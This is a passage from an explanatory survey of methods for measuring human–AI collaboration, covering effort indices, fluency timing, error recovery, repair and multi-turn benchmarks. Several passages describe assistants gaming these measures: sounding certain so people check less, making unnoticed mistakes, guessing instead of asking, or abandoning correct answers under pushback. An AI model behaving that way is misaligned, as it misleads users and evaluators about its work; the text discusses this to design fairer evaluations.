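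The weights don't necessarily carry over to other systems, as Walker and colleagues warned. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes a test on real systems for email, voice dialling and train times. When researchers fitted the formula to one system and applied it to another, it predicted satisfaction much better for the train system than for voice dialling.

The choice of survey question may matter even more with AI assistants. In one of Imai and colleagues' datasets, users' confidence rose with interaction cost, so a researcher who fitted the formula to confidence might find that longer sessions raised the assistant's score. The success measure is also hard to transfer, because a report on unpaid rent, unlike a departure city, can be correct in many ways, some more useful than others. Walker and colleagues acknowledged that their measure couldn't capture such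 differences.

### Timing the partners

Research on robots that share a workspace with people uses time instead of words. Hoffman (2019), in *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration*, set out measures of *fluency*, which is how well the partners' actions mesh. Four of them require only the start and end times of each action:

- *Human idle time* is the time during which the person does nothing.
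- *Robot idle time* is the same for the robot.
- *Concurrent activity* is the time during which both are active.
- *Functional delay* is the gap between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's next action that depends on it.

*MAD-TN* (Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel, 2019) gives the example of a person who seals a box that a robot then delivers. If the robot starts four seconds after the person finishes, the functional delay is four seconds. If it starts two seconds before the person finishes, the delay is minus two seconds, because the robot anticipated the person.

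The same calculations apply to a session with an assistant. Suppose an employee writes a request from minute 0 to minute 5, and the assistant works on it from minute 5 to minute 35. The employee answers a question from minute 15 to minute 20, while the assistant keeps working, and reads the result from minute 40 to minute 60. Each partner is idle for 30 of the 60 minutes. Both are active at the same time for 5 minutes, and the final functional delay is 5 minutes.

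These numbers are less informative than they would be at a workbench, because the trajectory doesn't show whether the employee spent the idle half-hour waiting or answering other email. The assistant's idle time doesn't burden the employee.

Even for robots, the link between timing and perceived fluency is uncertain. Hoffman showed people a simulated pair at work and found that viewers' ratings of fluency were related to human idle time and functional delay, but not to the other two measures. *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with videos of a real robot, using about 50 viewers for each comparison. Changing the timing had no effect on viewers' ratings of most of the eight statements. Most clearly, the team seemed more fluent when both partners spent more time active together and less time idle together. Participants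 in both studies were onlookers, and people doing the work might mind delays more.

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* proposed measures that fit coding agents better, because they concern robots that work alone for long stretches. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can keep working effectively without attention. *Attention demand* is the share of a person's attention the robot takes up, and *fan-out* is the number of robots one person can run at once. If an agent needs 5 minutes of instruction for every 20 minutes it works alone, its attention demand is 5 / 25, or 20%, and one person could in principle run five such agents. If the person also spends 15 minutes checking each result, the demand rises to 20 / 40, or 50%, and the fan-out falls to two, so leaving out checking would overstate fan-out by a factor of 2.5.

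### Plotting results against effort

Most of these measures treat the person's effort as something to reduce. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, disagree, at least for work in which people find out what they want by taking part. A data analyst may not know which questions to ask until the first results arrive, and a student who gets all the answers at once may learn nothing. Their method, *collaborative effort scaling*, plots the utility of the joint work against the user's effort. With a good agent, utility keeps rising as the user does more, and the user stays long enough to benefit. The method appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 conference under the title *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents*.

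The method summarizes the curve in three numbers. Let Uₖ be the utility after round k of a task, and take the average over all N tasks:

- Overall utility = (1/N) Σ max Uₖ
- Refinement gain = (1/N) Σ (max Uₖ − U at the first draft)
- Usability drop = (1/N) Σ (U when the user would give up − U at the end)

The user gives up after a set number of rounds without satisfactory progress. Suppose the utility over five rounds is 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. The overall utility is 0.7, and the refinement gain is 0.2. A user who tolerates two rounds without progress leaves after the third round with a utility of 0.5 instead of 0.6, so the usability drop is −0.1.

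Shen and colleagues tried this on travel planning, using the Collaborative Gym environment. GPT-4o played the user and had access to preferences that the initial request left out. Sessions could last up to 30 rounds. Utility was the average of two pass rates, one for common sense and one for the user's constraints, and effort was the number of rounds. The agents ran on models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, which newer models have long since surpassed, so the results are more useful for testing the measures than for comparing assistants. The table's last row shows an agent with an extra step for deciding whether to consult the user, and the last two columns give relative changes.

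| Model | Working alone | First draft | Best version | Final version | Refinement gain | Usability drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.617 | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.672 | 5.7% | −20.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.572 | 0.396 | 0.450 | 0.441 | 13.6% | −29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.518 | 0.483 | 0.507 | 0.479 | 4.9% | −20.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.482 | 0.498 | 0.534 | 0.496 | 7.1% | −18.0% |
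| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, extra step | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.687 | 0.637 | 6.2% | −33.7% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest refinement gain because its first drafts were so poor. Its best versions averaged 0.450, which was worse than the average first draft of every other model. The extra step raised its first drafts to 0.647 and its best versions to 0.687, the highest figure in the table, but cut its refinement gain by more than half. A developer who trained an agent for refinement gain alone could increase it by making the first drafts worse.

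The usability drop has the opposite fault. An agent that delivers a draft at once and never improves it has a drop of zero, because a user who leaves early misses nothing. Llama 3.1 comes closest, with the smallest drop even though its final versions were no better than its first drafts. Its drop wasn't zero, probably because some simulated users would have left before the first draft, when utility counts as zero. If so, the measure partly reflects how long the first draft takes. That would also explain why the extra step, which delays the start, gave all four models a larger drop.

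Overall utility is the most sensible of the three, but it credits the agent with the best version produced at any point, even if the user ends up with a worse one. GPT-4o's final plans were slightly worse on average than its first drafts. An agent could also raise its maximum by producing many different drafts, since one is likely to score well by luck. The user would have to read them all to find it, but counting rounds doesn't capture that effort. Shen and colleagues describe their set-up as deliberately oversimplified and suggest also counting the amount of text the user has to process.

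### Subtracting cost from quality

Imai and colleagues count that text. Their index has the same structure as PARADISE, but they fix the weights in advance instead of deriving them from satisfaction:

P = z(Q) − z(C)

C = user tokens + 0.5 × agent tokens

Q is the grade for the result, and z gives the z-score among all sessions on the same task. User tokens stand for the effort of writing, and agent tokens stand for the effort of reading. Agent tokens count half as much because reading is faster than writing.

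The two housing sessions show how the index works. Using words instead of tokens makes almost no difference, because z-scores don't depend on the unit. Suppose sessions on this task have an average grade of 7 with a standard deviation of 1, and an average effort of 2,500 with a standard deviation of 1,500.

| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 9 | 9 |
| C | 80 + 0.5 × 1,600 = 880 | 520 + 0.5 × 7,500 = 4,270 |
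| z(Q) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| z(C) | −1.08 | 1.18 |
| P | 3.08 | 0.82 |

The index separates two sessions that the examiner graded the same. But suppose a third employee writes 40 words, gets a 720-word report that barely passes with a 7, and stops there. The cost is 400, z(C) is −1.40, and P is 1.40, well above the second session's 0.82. The association's board might still prefer the excellent report that took longer. The third session ranks higher because the index gives one standard deviation of quality the same weight as one standard deviation of cost.

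The weight of 0.5 is also debatable. At the speeds used earlier, reading a word takes a sixth as long as typing one, so a weight of about 0.17 would match the time spent. Imai and colleagues tried weights from 0.5 to 2, user tokens alone, and the number of turns. The resulting session rankings correlated at 0.70 or higher. This is some evidence that the rankings are robust, but every version of the index contains the same z(Q), which guarantees some of the agreement.

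The 70-fold difference in cost mentioned earlier doesn't depend on the index at all. It comes from completed travel-planning sessions in the top quality group, where cost ranged from 854 to 60,324 tokens. The relationship between quality and cost also varied from task to task:

| Task | Correlation of quality with cost |
|---|---|
| Writing a related-work section | +0.55 |
| Travel planning | +0.27 |
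| Analyzing a table of data | −0.13 |
| Making a visualization | −0.48 |

Longer sessions were associated with better related-work sections (summaries of earlier research on a topic) but worse visualizations. These correlations don't show that session length affects quality, because people who care more about the result may keep going for longer, and people whose code fails need more exchanges. Still, a fixed penalty for length would count against the better related-work sessions, so developers shouldn't apply the same penalty to every task.

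### Did the better sessions contain more questions?

Imai and colleagues also compared the quarter of sessions with the highest P to the quarter with the lowest, 59 sessions each. In the top quarter, 44% of the agent's turns contained probing, such as a clarifying question, compared with 27% in the bottom quarter. (A table in their appendix gives 51% and 25%.) Users made an average of 0.22 repairs per session in the top quarter and 0.83 in the bottom quarter. They concluded that in productive sessions the agent clarifies early, which saves the user repair work later.

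That explanation is plausible, but the way they sorted the sessions would produce much of the pattern anyway. Every repair adds tokens, which raise C and lower P. Sessions with many repairs would therefore end up at the bottom even if repairs had no effect on quality.

The result for probing is weaker still, because agents averaged 1.81 probes per session in both groups. Probes made up a larger share of agent turns in the top group (44%, against 27%) only because its sessions were shorter, with about four agent turns rather than about seven. Imai and colleagues report the equal counts and take them to mean that productive sessions achieve the same clarification in about half the turns. But some requests may instead have been clearer from the start, which would have kept those sessions short however many questions the agent asked.

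The evidence on repairs holds up better. They were about twice as common per turn in the bottom quarter (8% against 4%), so longer sessions don't fully explain the difference. Agents in the top quarter also probed more in the first 30% of a session (48% of turns against 31%). But in a session with four agent turns, that period is about one turn, so a single opening question has a large effect on the figure. Across all sessions, the rate of probing was almost unrelated to P in the data-analysis and visualization tasks.

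Imai and colleagues describe these patterns as correlational and call for experiments. The obvious experiment would randomly assign users to an assistant that asks questions early or one that doesn't, then report quality and effort separately.

### What the counts leave out

A token count gives the same measure of effort for 1,500 words that an employee can accept at a glance as for 1,500 words in which every figure needs checking. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that the length of an output does not indicate how long it takes to verify. That time depends on how new the contribution is, what evidence is available, how much the person knows and what would happen if the output were wrong. Checking may involve reading the original sources or repeating an analysis, even when the output turns out to be right.

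Thinking is harder still to count, and a shorter message can require more of it. Walker's *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning* analyzed calls to a radio programme on personal finance and found that about 12% of the utterances repeated something or stated what the listener could have inferred. In one of Walker's examples, someone suggests walking along Walnut Street and adds that it's shorter. The companion already knows this, but the reminder saves them the effort of recalling it. In Walker's simulations, such apparently wasteful talk helped when a task required complex inferences or left little room for error. Measuring effort by token count adds the extra words without subtracting the thinking they save.

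Direct timings of people checking AI output are scarce. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks. In one of GDPval's workflows, a person reviews every output from GPT-5, which takes about 28% of the time the person would need to do the task unaided. Even an instant, faultless answer could therefore save at most 72% of that time, which limits the speedup to a factor of 3.6.

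Lijo argues that minutes saved are meaningless without the number of additional errors that get through, and combines the two into a break-even cost. Suppose an assistant saves an employee 30 minutes per report, but 5 more reports in every 100 go out with an error. The assistant saves 50 hours per 100 reports, so it is worth using only if each additional error takes less than 10 hours to fix.

In Lijo's model, a worker who knows how reliable the AI is checks less as it improves, so the rate at which errors get through stays the same until the AI is good enough that checking is no longer worth the time. Checking time falls slowly, with the logarithm of the error rate, so cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% saves as many minutes as cutting it from 1% to 0.1%. A worker who trusts the AI too much finishes sooner but loses more time overall once the missed errors are counted. Lijo tested two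 of the model's predictions in a small experiment, but the reviewers were AIs checking AI drafts, so how closely human checkers follow the model is still unknown.

Even detailed records can leave out how much work the person did. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes how GPT-5.4 Pro helped settle a mathematical question about a machine-learning algorithm. The paper lists 21 prompts for verification, which took the model about 12.5 hours to answer, but that figure doesn't include the time the researchers spent checking the answers. The paper nevertheless concludes that the collaboration mostly shifted human effort from producing arguments to verifying them. Shen and colleagues describe a mathematics professor who found one of the AI's conjectures useful, but judged that working without the AI would have been faster because so many of its proofs contained subtle errors.

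*Effort shifting* means moving work from one partner to the other without reducing the total. An assistant can do this by returning an outline of the rent report with a note on where to paste the figures. Doing less work this way improves the index, because the short reply takes little effort to read and the employee does the pasting in a spreadsheet that isn't part of the trajectory.

Work can also pass to someone outside the session. Suppose the employee in the second housing session had overlooked the missing estate and sent the third version to the board. That would have saved about 21 of the 44 minutes of typing and reading. If a finance officer then spent 40 minutes tracing the wrong total, the association would have lost about 19 minutes overall. None of the measures above tracks a document after the session ends. To measure this extra work, a researcher would have to ask the recipients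 how long they spent on corrections, or look for the corrections in later versions.

### Guessing instead of asking

In the first housing session, the employee gave a 25-word answer to the assistant's 30-word question. Counting words instead of tokens, C = 25 + 15 = 40. In the second, the assistant's wrong guess about "last year" led to a 45-word correction and another 1,500 words to read, so C = 45 + 750 = 795.

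If the employee notices every wrong guess, asking takes less effort than guessing whenever the assistant would guess wrong more than about 5% of the time (40 / 795). But a wrong guess that nobody notices adds no effort. If the assistant guesses wrong 30% of the time and the employee always notices, guessing takes an average effort of 0.3 × 795, or about 239, which is six times as much as asking. If the employee notices only one wrong guess in ten, the average falls to about 24, which is less than asking. Asking and guessing take equal effort when the employee notices about one wrong guess in six.

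The quality grade ought to prevent this, but only if the grader has enough information. In Imai and colleagues' study, the AI judge received the original request and the final result. A report on January to December fits the words "last year", so a judge with only that information has no reason to mark it down. The assistant would then score higher for an undetected wrong guess than for asking.

Other measures can reward the wrong behaviour too:

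| Measure | How to improve it without better collaboration |
|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | Sound certain, so that the person checks less and reports less effort |
| Repair count in PARADISE | Make mistakes that the person is unlikely to notice |
| Human idle time | Send progress messages that keep the person busy |
| Functional delay | Start work before the person has finished explaining |
| Fan-out | Never ask for attention, even when a decision belongs to the person |

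Researchers can close part of the loophole by having the person write down what they want before the session, including details they might not think to mention, and grading the result against that note. The employee's note would read "April to March", and the wrong guess would lower the grade whether or not the employee noticed it. This only works for preferences people have before they start. It also penalizes an assistant for following a person who changes their mind for a good reason halfway through.

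## Measuring recovery from errors

A count of repairs shows only how often someone had to correct something. To learn how long a mistake stood, who found it, and how much other work had come to depend on it, a researcher can split recovery into five events: the error, its detection, the diagnosis of its cause, its correction, and the repair of later work that relied on it.

### Timing each step

An employee of a housing association asks an assistant to merge two spreadsheets of tenancies, total the unpaid rent, draw a chart and draft a letter to the board. Some tenancies appear in both spreadsheets, and the assistant counts them twice. The employee later sees that the merged table has more tenancies than the association has homes. The assistant traces this to the duplicates and removes them, but the chart and the letter still show the old total until the employee points it out.

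| Event | Minute | Minutes since previous event | Who did it | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error occurs | 4 | – | Assistant | – |
| Error noticed | 16 | 12 | Employee | 0 |
| Cause found | 19 | 3 | Assistant | 2 |
| Table corrected | 21 | 2 | Assistant | 2 |
| Chart and letter corrected | 33 | 12 | Assistant, after a reminder | 1 |

The assistant scores 2 for each step it completes without help, 1 if it needs a hint or a reminder, and 0 if the person does it or nobody does. In this example, it scores 5 out of 8. Recovery took 29 minutes, including 24 minutes spent noticing the error and cleaning up after it. A researcher who timed only from the complaint to the corrected table would record 5 minutes.

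The times apply to the pair as a whole, because the wrong total does the same harm whichever partner finds it. How the partners divided the work is reflected in the scores. Both the times and the scores would have been better if the assistant had compared its row count with the number of homes at minute 5.

Errors that nobody notices have no recovery time, so leaving them out of the average makes a careless pair look better than it is. If one pair corrects nine of its ten errors after an average of 10 minutes, and another corrects two of ten after an average of 1 minute, the second has the better average. Reporting the share of all errors corrected within a given time is safer. *UserSWE* (2026) uses a similar format for 11 coding agents on 72 tasks, reporting the share of tasks resolved within the first k turns. Counting turns instead of minutes also avoids treating breaks as slow recovery.

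Some of the times in the table can't be read directly from the trajectory. It shows when the employee complained, which may be several minutes after they first had doubts. Someone who knows the right answer has to go back through the record to find when the error occurred.

### Who starts a repair and who completes it

Conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday talk, distinguish starting a repair from completing it. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) classified repairs by who takes each step, either "self" (the speaker whose words caused the trouble) or "other" (the partner).

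| | Self completes | Other completes |
|---|---|---|
| Self starts | "For the calendar year, sorry, the financial year." | "The estate by the canal, what's it called?" "Mill Lane." |
| Other starts | "Last year's rent." "Which year?" "April to March." | "Last year was January to December." "No, April to March." |

Self-repair is much more common than other-repair. Speakers get the first chance to fix their own words, and a listener who notices a problem often asks about it, which gives the speaker another chance to fix it. Schegloff and colleagues used "preference" to mean this pattern in how people take turns, not a speaker's wish.

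They also deliberately chose the word "repair" over "correction". Schegloff explains in *The Relevance of Repair to Syntax-for-Conversation* that people deal with trouble in hearing or understanding even when nobody has made an identifiable error, so counting repairs does not measure how many mistakes were made.

The classes apply to a session with an assistant, as long as the researcher also records whether "self" is the person or the AI. Starting a repair of the assistant's work takes effort from the person, who may not need to do anything if the assistant starts the repair itself. But the proportions aren't comparable with those in speech, because the chat record leaves out some self-repairs. A person can delete a wrong word before sending a message, and an assistant can revise its answer before replying.

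An assistant can also increase the share of repairs it starts itself by making small mistakes and promptly correcting them. When a user asks "Are you sure?", it may replace a right answer with a wrong one, which looks like a successful repair to anyone who doesn't check the answer.

### Counting errors on ordinary flights

Aviation researchers also studied what happens after a mistake. In the threat-and-error model, a *threat* comes from outside the crew, such as bad weather or a faulty instrument, while an *error* is a mistake the crew makes. Crews meet both every day, and Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) argue in *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* that what matters is how crews manage them.

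In a line operations safety audit, expert observers sit in on normal flights. *Models of threat, error, and CRM in flight operations* (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999) describes how they code each threat, each error and how the crew handles them, without crews being penalized for what the observers see. A crew can trap an error before it has consequences, fail to respond to it, or make it worse. The observers record the outcome separately from the crew's response, because an ignored error may turn out to be harmless.

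That separation is useful for assistants too. Imagine that an audit of 40 sessions finds 50 errors, of which the partners trapped 26, ignored 20 and made 4 worse. The trap rate is only 52%, but if 15 of the ignored errors were typing mistakes in a draft that nobody else would read, the partners were right to leave them alone. That leaves 9 errors to explain, 5 that were ignored and 4 that were made worse.

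Distinguishing threats from errors also makes comparisons fairer. A mislabelled column in a spreadsheet is a threat, and using the wrong column is an error. If one assistant makes more errors than another, a researcher can check whether it was given messier files.

Some of the method is harder to transfer. A flight has written procedures, so an observer can usually tell when a crew departs from them. A report on unpaid rent has few such rules, so the observer needs another standard, such as a note from the employee about what the report should contain. The promise of no consequences also matters, because employees who expect their manager to read the transcripts may correct the assistant's work outside the chat, where the audit misses it. The aviation industry's *LOSA Manual* presents the audit as a tool for organizations to develop countermeasures to errors, but a developer who wants to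 rank assistants has more reason to want errors to go unnoticed.

### Roadblocks in a simulated drone mission

Nancy Cooke, Jamie Gorman and colleagues use a *perturbation*, a disturbance put into a session on purpose to see how the partners respond. This means they don't have to wait for something to go wrong, as auditors do.

Some researchers study recovery in teams that operate a simulated drone from the ground. A pilot flies it, a navigator plans the route, and a photographer takes pictures of targets. During a mission, the researchers insert a roadblock, for example by cutting the link between the navigator and the pilot. They then check whether the members who could notice the problem do notice it, whether they tell those who need to know, and whether the team acts together to overcome it. With the link cut, the navigator might notice that the pilot has stopped answering and ask the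 photographer to pass on the next waypoint.

This scoring measures whether the right information reached the right person in time to be useful, so every member doesn't have to know everything. Researchers can see this in the messages and the flight path, without a questionnaire. A member who notices the problem but keeps quiet gets credit only for noticing.

The researchers also measure how long the team takes to settle afterwards. Grimm, Demir and colleagues, in *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, used *entropy*, which is high when a team is reorganizing and low when its pattern of activity is stable. If pᵢ is the share of recent activity that falls into category i, then:

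H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose a team sends four kinds of message. In a quiet stretch, 70% of messages are of one kind and 10% are of each of the others, so the Shannon entropy, H, is 1.36 bits. After a roadblock, the team uses all four kinds equally, and H rises to 2 bits. A researcher calculates H over a moving window of a few minutes and times how long H takes to return to its usual range.

A short settling time can mean that the team adapted quickly, or that nobody noticed the roadblock and so entropy never rose. Settling time is informative only alongside a record of whether the team overcame the problem.

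### A synthetic teammate

Cooke and colleagues studied what happens when a program takes the pilot's role on a three-member team. They started with two experiments in which all the members were human. Cooke and Myers (2013), in *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, report that the first compared text chat with speech and found differences in coordination, particularly because of the lag in chat. In the second, two members were told either that the third was a person in another location or that it was a synthetic agent. Preliminary observations suggested that people ignored the supposed agent and wrote to it more tersely.

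The agent's abilities can't explain that result, since there was no agent. A recovery test has the same problem, because an assistant can't fix a fault that the person didn't mention. Researchers should therefore record what the person told the assistant before blaming it for failing to act.

The main experiment compared 30 teams, ten with each of three kinds of pilot. The pilot was either another participant, an experienced member of the research staff who asked for and passed on information at the right moments, or a synthetic agent built on a computer model of human cognition. The navigator and photographer were always human participants. Everyone communicated by text, and each team flew five 40-minute missions with roadblocks.

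Teams with the experienced pilot performed best and dealt best with the roadblocks. Their coordination was less rigid than that of teams with the synthetic pilot, but more stable than that of teams made up entirely of new participants. A researcher who took stability as a sign of good teamwork would have ranked the teams with the synthetic pilot first.

The study had a small sample of ten teams per condition, and its agent predates large language models. The agent understood a narrow range of messages and rarely anticipated what its teammates needed, so its rigidity is poor evidence about current assistants. The finding about measurement should hold up better because it concerns how to interpret the score.

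With one person and one assistant, messages can go in only two directions, so a researcher would have to calculate entropy over kinds of message or action instead, such as questions, corrections, file edits and tests. An assistant that answers everything in the same format would then look stable whatever it was doing.

### Wrong assumptions that persist

The problems in the drone missions came from outside the team, but assistants also cause problems themselves by committing to an answer before they know enough. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), the standard demonstration of this, tested 15 models from 2025 and earlier.

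The researchers took complete instructions from existing tests and split them into pieces. In one problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raises its value by 150%. In the split version, the simulated user first asks how much profit Josh made, then gives at most one detail per turn. The researchers also gave the same model the complete instruction in one message. They used six kinds of task and ran each instruction ten times, producing more than 200,000 conversations in total.

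Models scored an average of 39% lower when they received the information in pieces. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93% to 46% on database queries. To see why, Laban and colleagues separated a model's best performance from its consistency. *Aptitude* is the 90th percentile of a model's scores over repeated runs of an instruction, and *unreliability* is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% while unreliability rose by 112%, so the models could often still solve the task, but they did so much less consistently.

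When Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into one message, models kept 95% of their original score, so dividing the task into pieces did little harm by itself. In another condition, they ended the split conversation by telling the model that its earlier answers were wrong and restating every piece. Scores improved but stayed below those for a single message. The model had all the information by then, so its earlier attempts, which were still in the conversation, evidently got in the way. The researchers also found that models proposed full solutions too early and relied too much on them afterwards.

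The user in the main condition never pointed out mistakes, so the assistant had to notice them on its own. A real user would often object. But the scoring was generous, because each conversation received the score of its best answer, even if a worse one followed.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop in multi-turn performance to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, and disputes that it comes from a lack of ability. The paper reports a method that considerably reduces the drop. For someone measuring recovery, the dispute is about whether time is spent noticing a wrong assumption or correcting it.

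When Laban's team repeated the test on newer models, from GPT-5 onward, the drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) applied the design to ten models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Accuracy fell by 11.7% on average and unreliability rose by 47%. Repeating the earlier turns nearly closed the gap for some retrieval systems. Rewording the question as a series of clues distorted the search and caused part of the loss, which is a different fault from repeating an earlier wrong answer. In other cases the search found the right documents, but the model failed to combine them.

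Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, made the user harder to follow. Their simulated user reveals details, changes some of them and switches from one task to a related one, with two changes of each type per conversation. The last turn always arrives at a problem from an existing test, so the original answer key still applies. These are the percentages of problems solved:

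| Model | Math, one message | Math, changing requests | Coding, one message | Coding, changing requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 | 80.5 | 86 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 | 82.0 | 86 | 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 | 79.5 | 86 | 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 | 78.5 | 76 | 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 | 82.0 | 72 | 0 |

GPT 5.1's zero is weak evidence about recovery, because the agent tended to use up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on searching through the code. The math results are stronger evidence, because all nine models tested lost between 16% and 23% of their accuracy on school-level problems that they solve almost perfectly in one message. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) identifies one likely reason, which is that models treat something the user has withdrawn as if it still applied.

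In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to handle instructions split across several messages as they would the same instructions in a single message. The models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. The gap is therefore avoidable, and developers can evidently train for this test, but success on split instructions doesn't guarantee recovery from other kinds of trouble.

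### When the user edits the code

In all of these tests, the user only sends messages, but programmers who work with an agent also change the files themselves. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that users changed the code in 59% of the recorded sessions it analyzed, and built a perturbation test based on those changes.

A separate program writes a small, plausible-looking edit that conflicts with the task and changes seven lines on average. The researchers keep an edit only if the tests fail with the edit alone, pass with a known correct repair, and fail when the two are combined. An agent therefore can't succeed by adding the right repair and leaving the edit in place. The edit appears up to three times, when the agent opens the relevant code, with a message attributing it to the user.

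Nine models attempted 200 tasks three times in each condition. The edits lowered the share of tasks solved by 7.7 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.2% to 83.3% and GPT 5.5 from 80.5% to 79.2%. MiniMax M2.7 fell from 76.5% to 62.7% and dropped from third place to eighth. On a harder set of 25 tasks, the two leading models lost 10 and 8 points.

Tan and colleagues checked whether any interruption would lower scores as much. Across seven of the models, the average changed by only 0.1 points with harmless edits but fell by 7.2 points with conflicting edits. This control is the best feature of the design because it links the loss to the conflict rather than to interruptions in general.

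Among failed runs on tasks the model had solved without interference, 63.3% ended with the user's conflicting code still active. In another 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with something wrong, and in 11.6% it had fixed only part of the problem. Claude Opus 4.8 kept the conflicting code in 17.2% of its failures but wrote a wrong replacement in 37.9%. Two agents can thus have the same recovery rate but need different improvements. The number of tests an agent ran after the edit differed little between successful and failed runs. Success depended more on whether the tests covered the affected behaviour.

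Keeping the user's code is not always a failure to recover, though. The message attributes the change to the user, and a considerate partner might ask before undoing it, but the agents worked only through a command line and couldn't ask. The conflicting edit is also always wrong, so an agent that reversed every user edit would do well. The harmless edits wouldn't necessarily reveal this behavior, because the agent may solve the task without them. A fuller test would include edits that correct the agent's own mistakes, so that reversing them lowers the score.

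### When the user corrects the agent

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, measure how much correction an agent needs. They rebuilt 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded coding sessions. A simulated user follows the original user's aims but speaks only when the agent's progress calls for it. The score is:

User Correction = corrections + 0.2 × nudges

A correction states that the work is wrong or incomplete, while a nudge only expresses doubt. Two corrections and three nudges give a score of 2.6. Claude Opus 4.8 had an average score of 1.38 and passed 63% of tasks, while MiniMax-2.7 averaged 2.17 and passed 40%. Across seven models, those with lower scores tended to pass more tasks (correlation of −0.92).

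Wu and colleagues conclude that stronger agents need less steering. That is probably true, but the simulated user is designed to speak up when the work goes off track, so worse work gets more corrections. The score also doesn't measure how the agent responded to a correction. An agent that fixes a fault after being told once gets the same score as one that ignores the correction, provided the user doesn't repeat the complaint. Recording whether each correction had taken effect by the end would distinguish the two agents.

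*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that by examining why sessions fail. Its simulated user starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's files, and adds requirements and criticism as the work proceeds. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of 75 tasks when it had the full instructions at the start but 26.7% with this user, and GPT 5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. An AI judge labelled the causes of failure in 287 sessions. About a third of the labels were for technical bugs and another third were for requirements that the agent had received but never carried out. In 12%, the simulated user had omitted necessary information, which is a fault in the test.

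By these labels, agents seldom broke something that already worked. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) found much more of this in older models. Over eight turns of changing requirements, 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, lost some previously correct behaviour, and later turns rarely restored it.

### Designing a fair fault test

A session in which nothing goes wrong has no recovery score, and giving it a zero or a perfect score would be arbitrary. RealCLI, mentioned at the start, also scores recovery, but a comparison is fair only if every assistant has comparable errors to recover from. The usual solution is to *seed* faults, or introduce them deliberately, as SWE-Touch does. For the housing association, a researcher could put a duplicated block of tenancies into the source file, or have the assistant's first draft leave out an estate,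 and record who notices.

Seeded faults also help to estimate how many natural errors went unnoticed. If the partners find 6 of 8 seeded faults, their detection rate is 75%. If they also find 9 natural errors, there were probably about 12, so about 3 are still in the report. This estimate depends on the seeded faults being as hard to spot as the natural ones. If they are easier to spot, the estimate of remaining errors will be too low.

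Seeding avoids giving an assistant credit for fixing its own errors. An assistant that makes ten errors and fixes nine has a recovery rate of 90%, while one that makes two and fixes one has a rate of 50%. Yet each leaves one error, and the first has probably taken up more of the employee's time. Researchers should calculate the recovery rate from seeded faults, which are the same for every assistant, and report separately how many errors each assistant made and how many remained.

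A quick fix can introduce new errors. When told about the duplicates, the assistant could delete every tenant who appears more than once, including those who rent two properties. The table then has a believable number of rows and the employee is satisfied after two minutes, but the total is now too low. Evaluators should therefore check all of the final work, including the parts that were right before the error. Recovery time should be measured until the work passes that check, not until the assistant says it has fixed the problem.

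Developers can also train an assistant on a published set of faults until it recognizes them. It would learn to look for duplicated rows, for example, without getting better at noticing that a total makes no sense. Using new faults in each round of testing makes it harder to train for the test, especially if they differ in kind and not just in detail. Testers can keep some of the old faults for comparison, to see how much an assistant has memorized. If it recovers from 90% of the published faults but only 65% of equally difficult new ones, the 65% is the better estimate of how often it will recover from unfamiliar mistakes.

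If a researcher plants a false figure in a real rent report and neither partner notices it, the figure may reach the board. Seeding therefore belongs in exercises with copied files, or needs someone to remove any remaining planted errors before the report leaves the session. People may look for mistakes more carefully in an exercise than in ordinary work, so their measured detection rate is likely to be too high. An audit of ordinary sessions avoids this problem, but it can only cover errors that happen to occur.

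## Measuring shared understanding and reliance

The employee who merged two tenancy spreadsheets spotted the duplicates by comparing the table with the number of homes the association has, a check the assistant never made. Whether a pair catches a mistake depends partly on what each partner knows and on whether each knows what the other knows. Researchers have measured this knowledge in human teams since the early 1990s, mostly by questioning members separately and comparing their answers.

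### Comparing mental models

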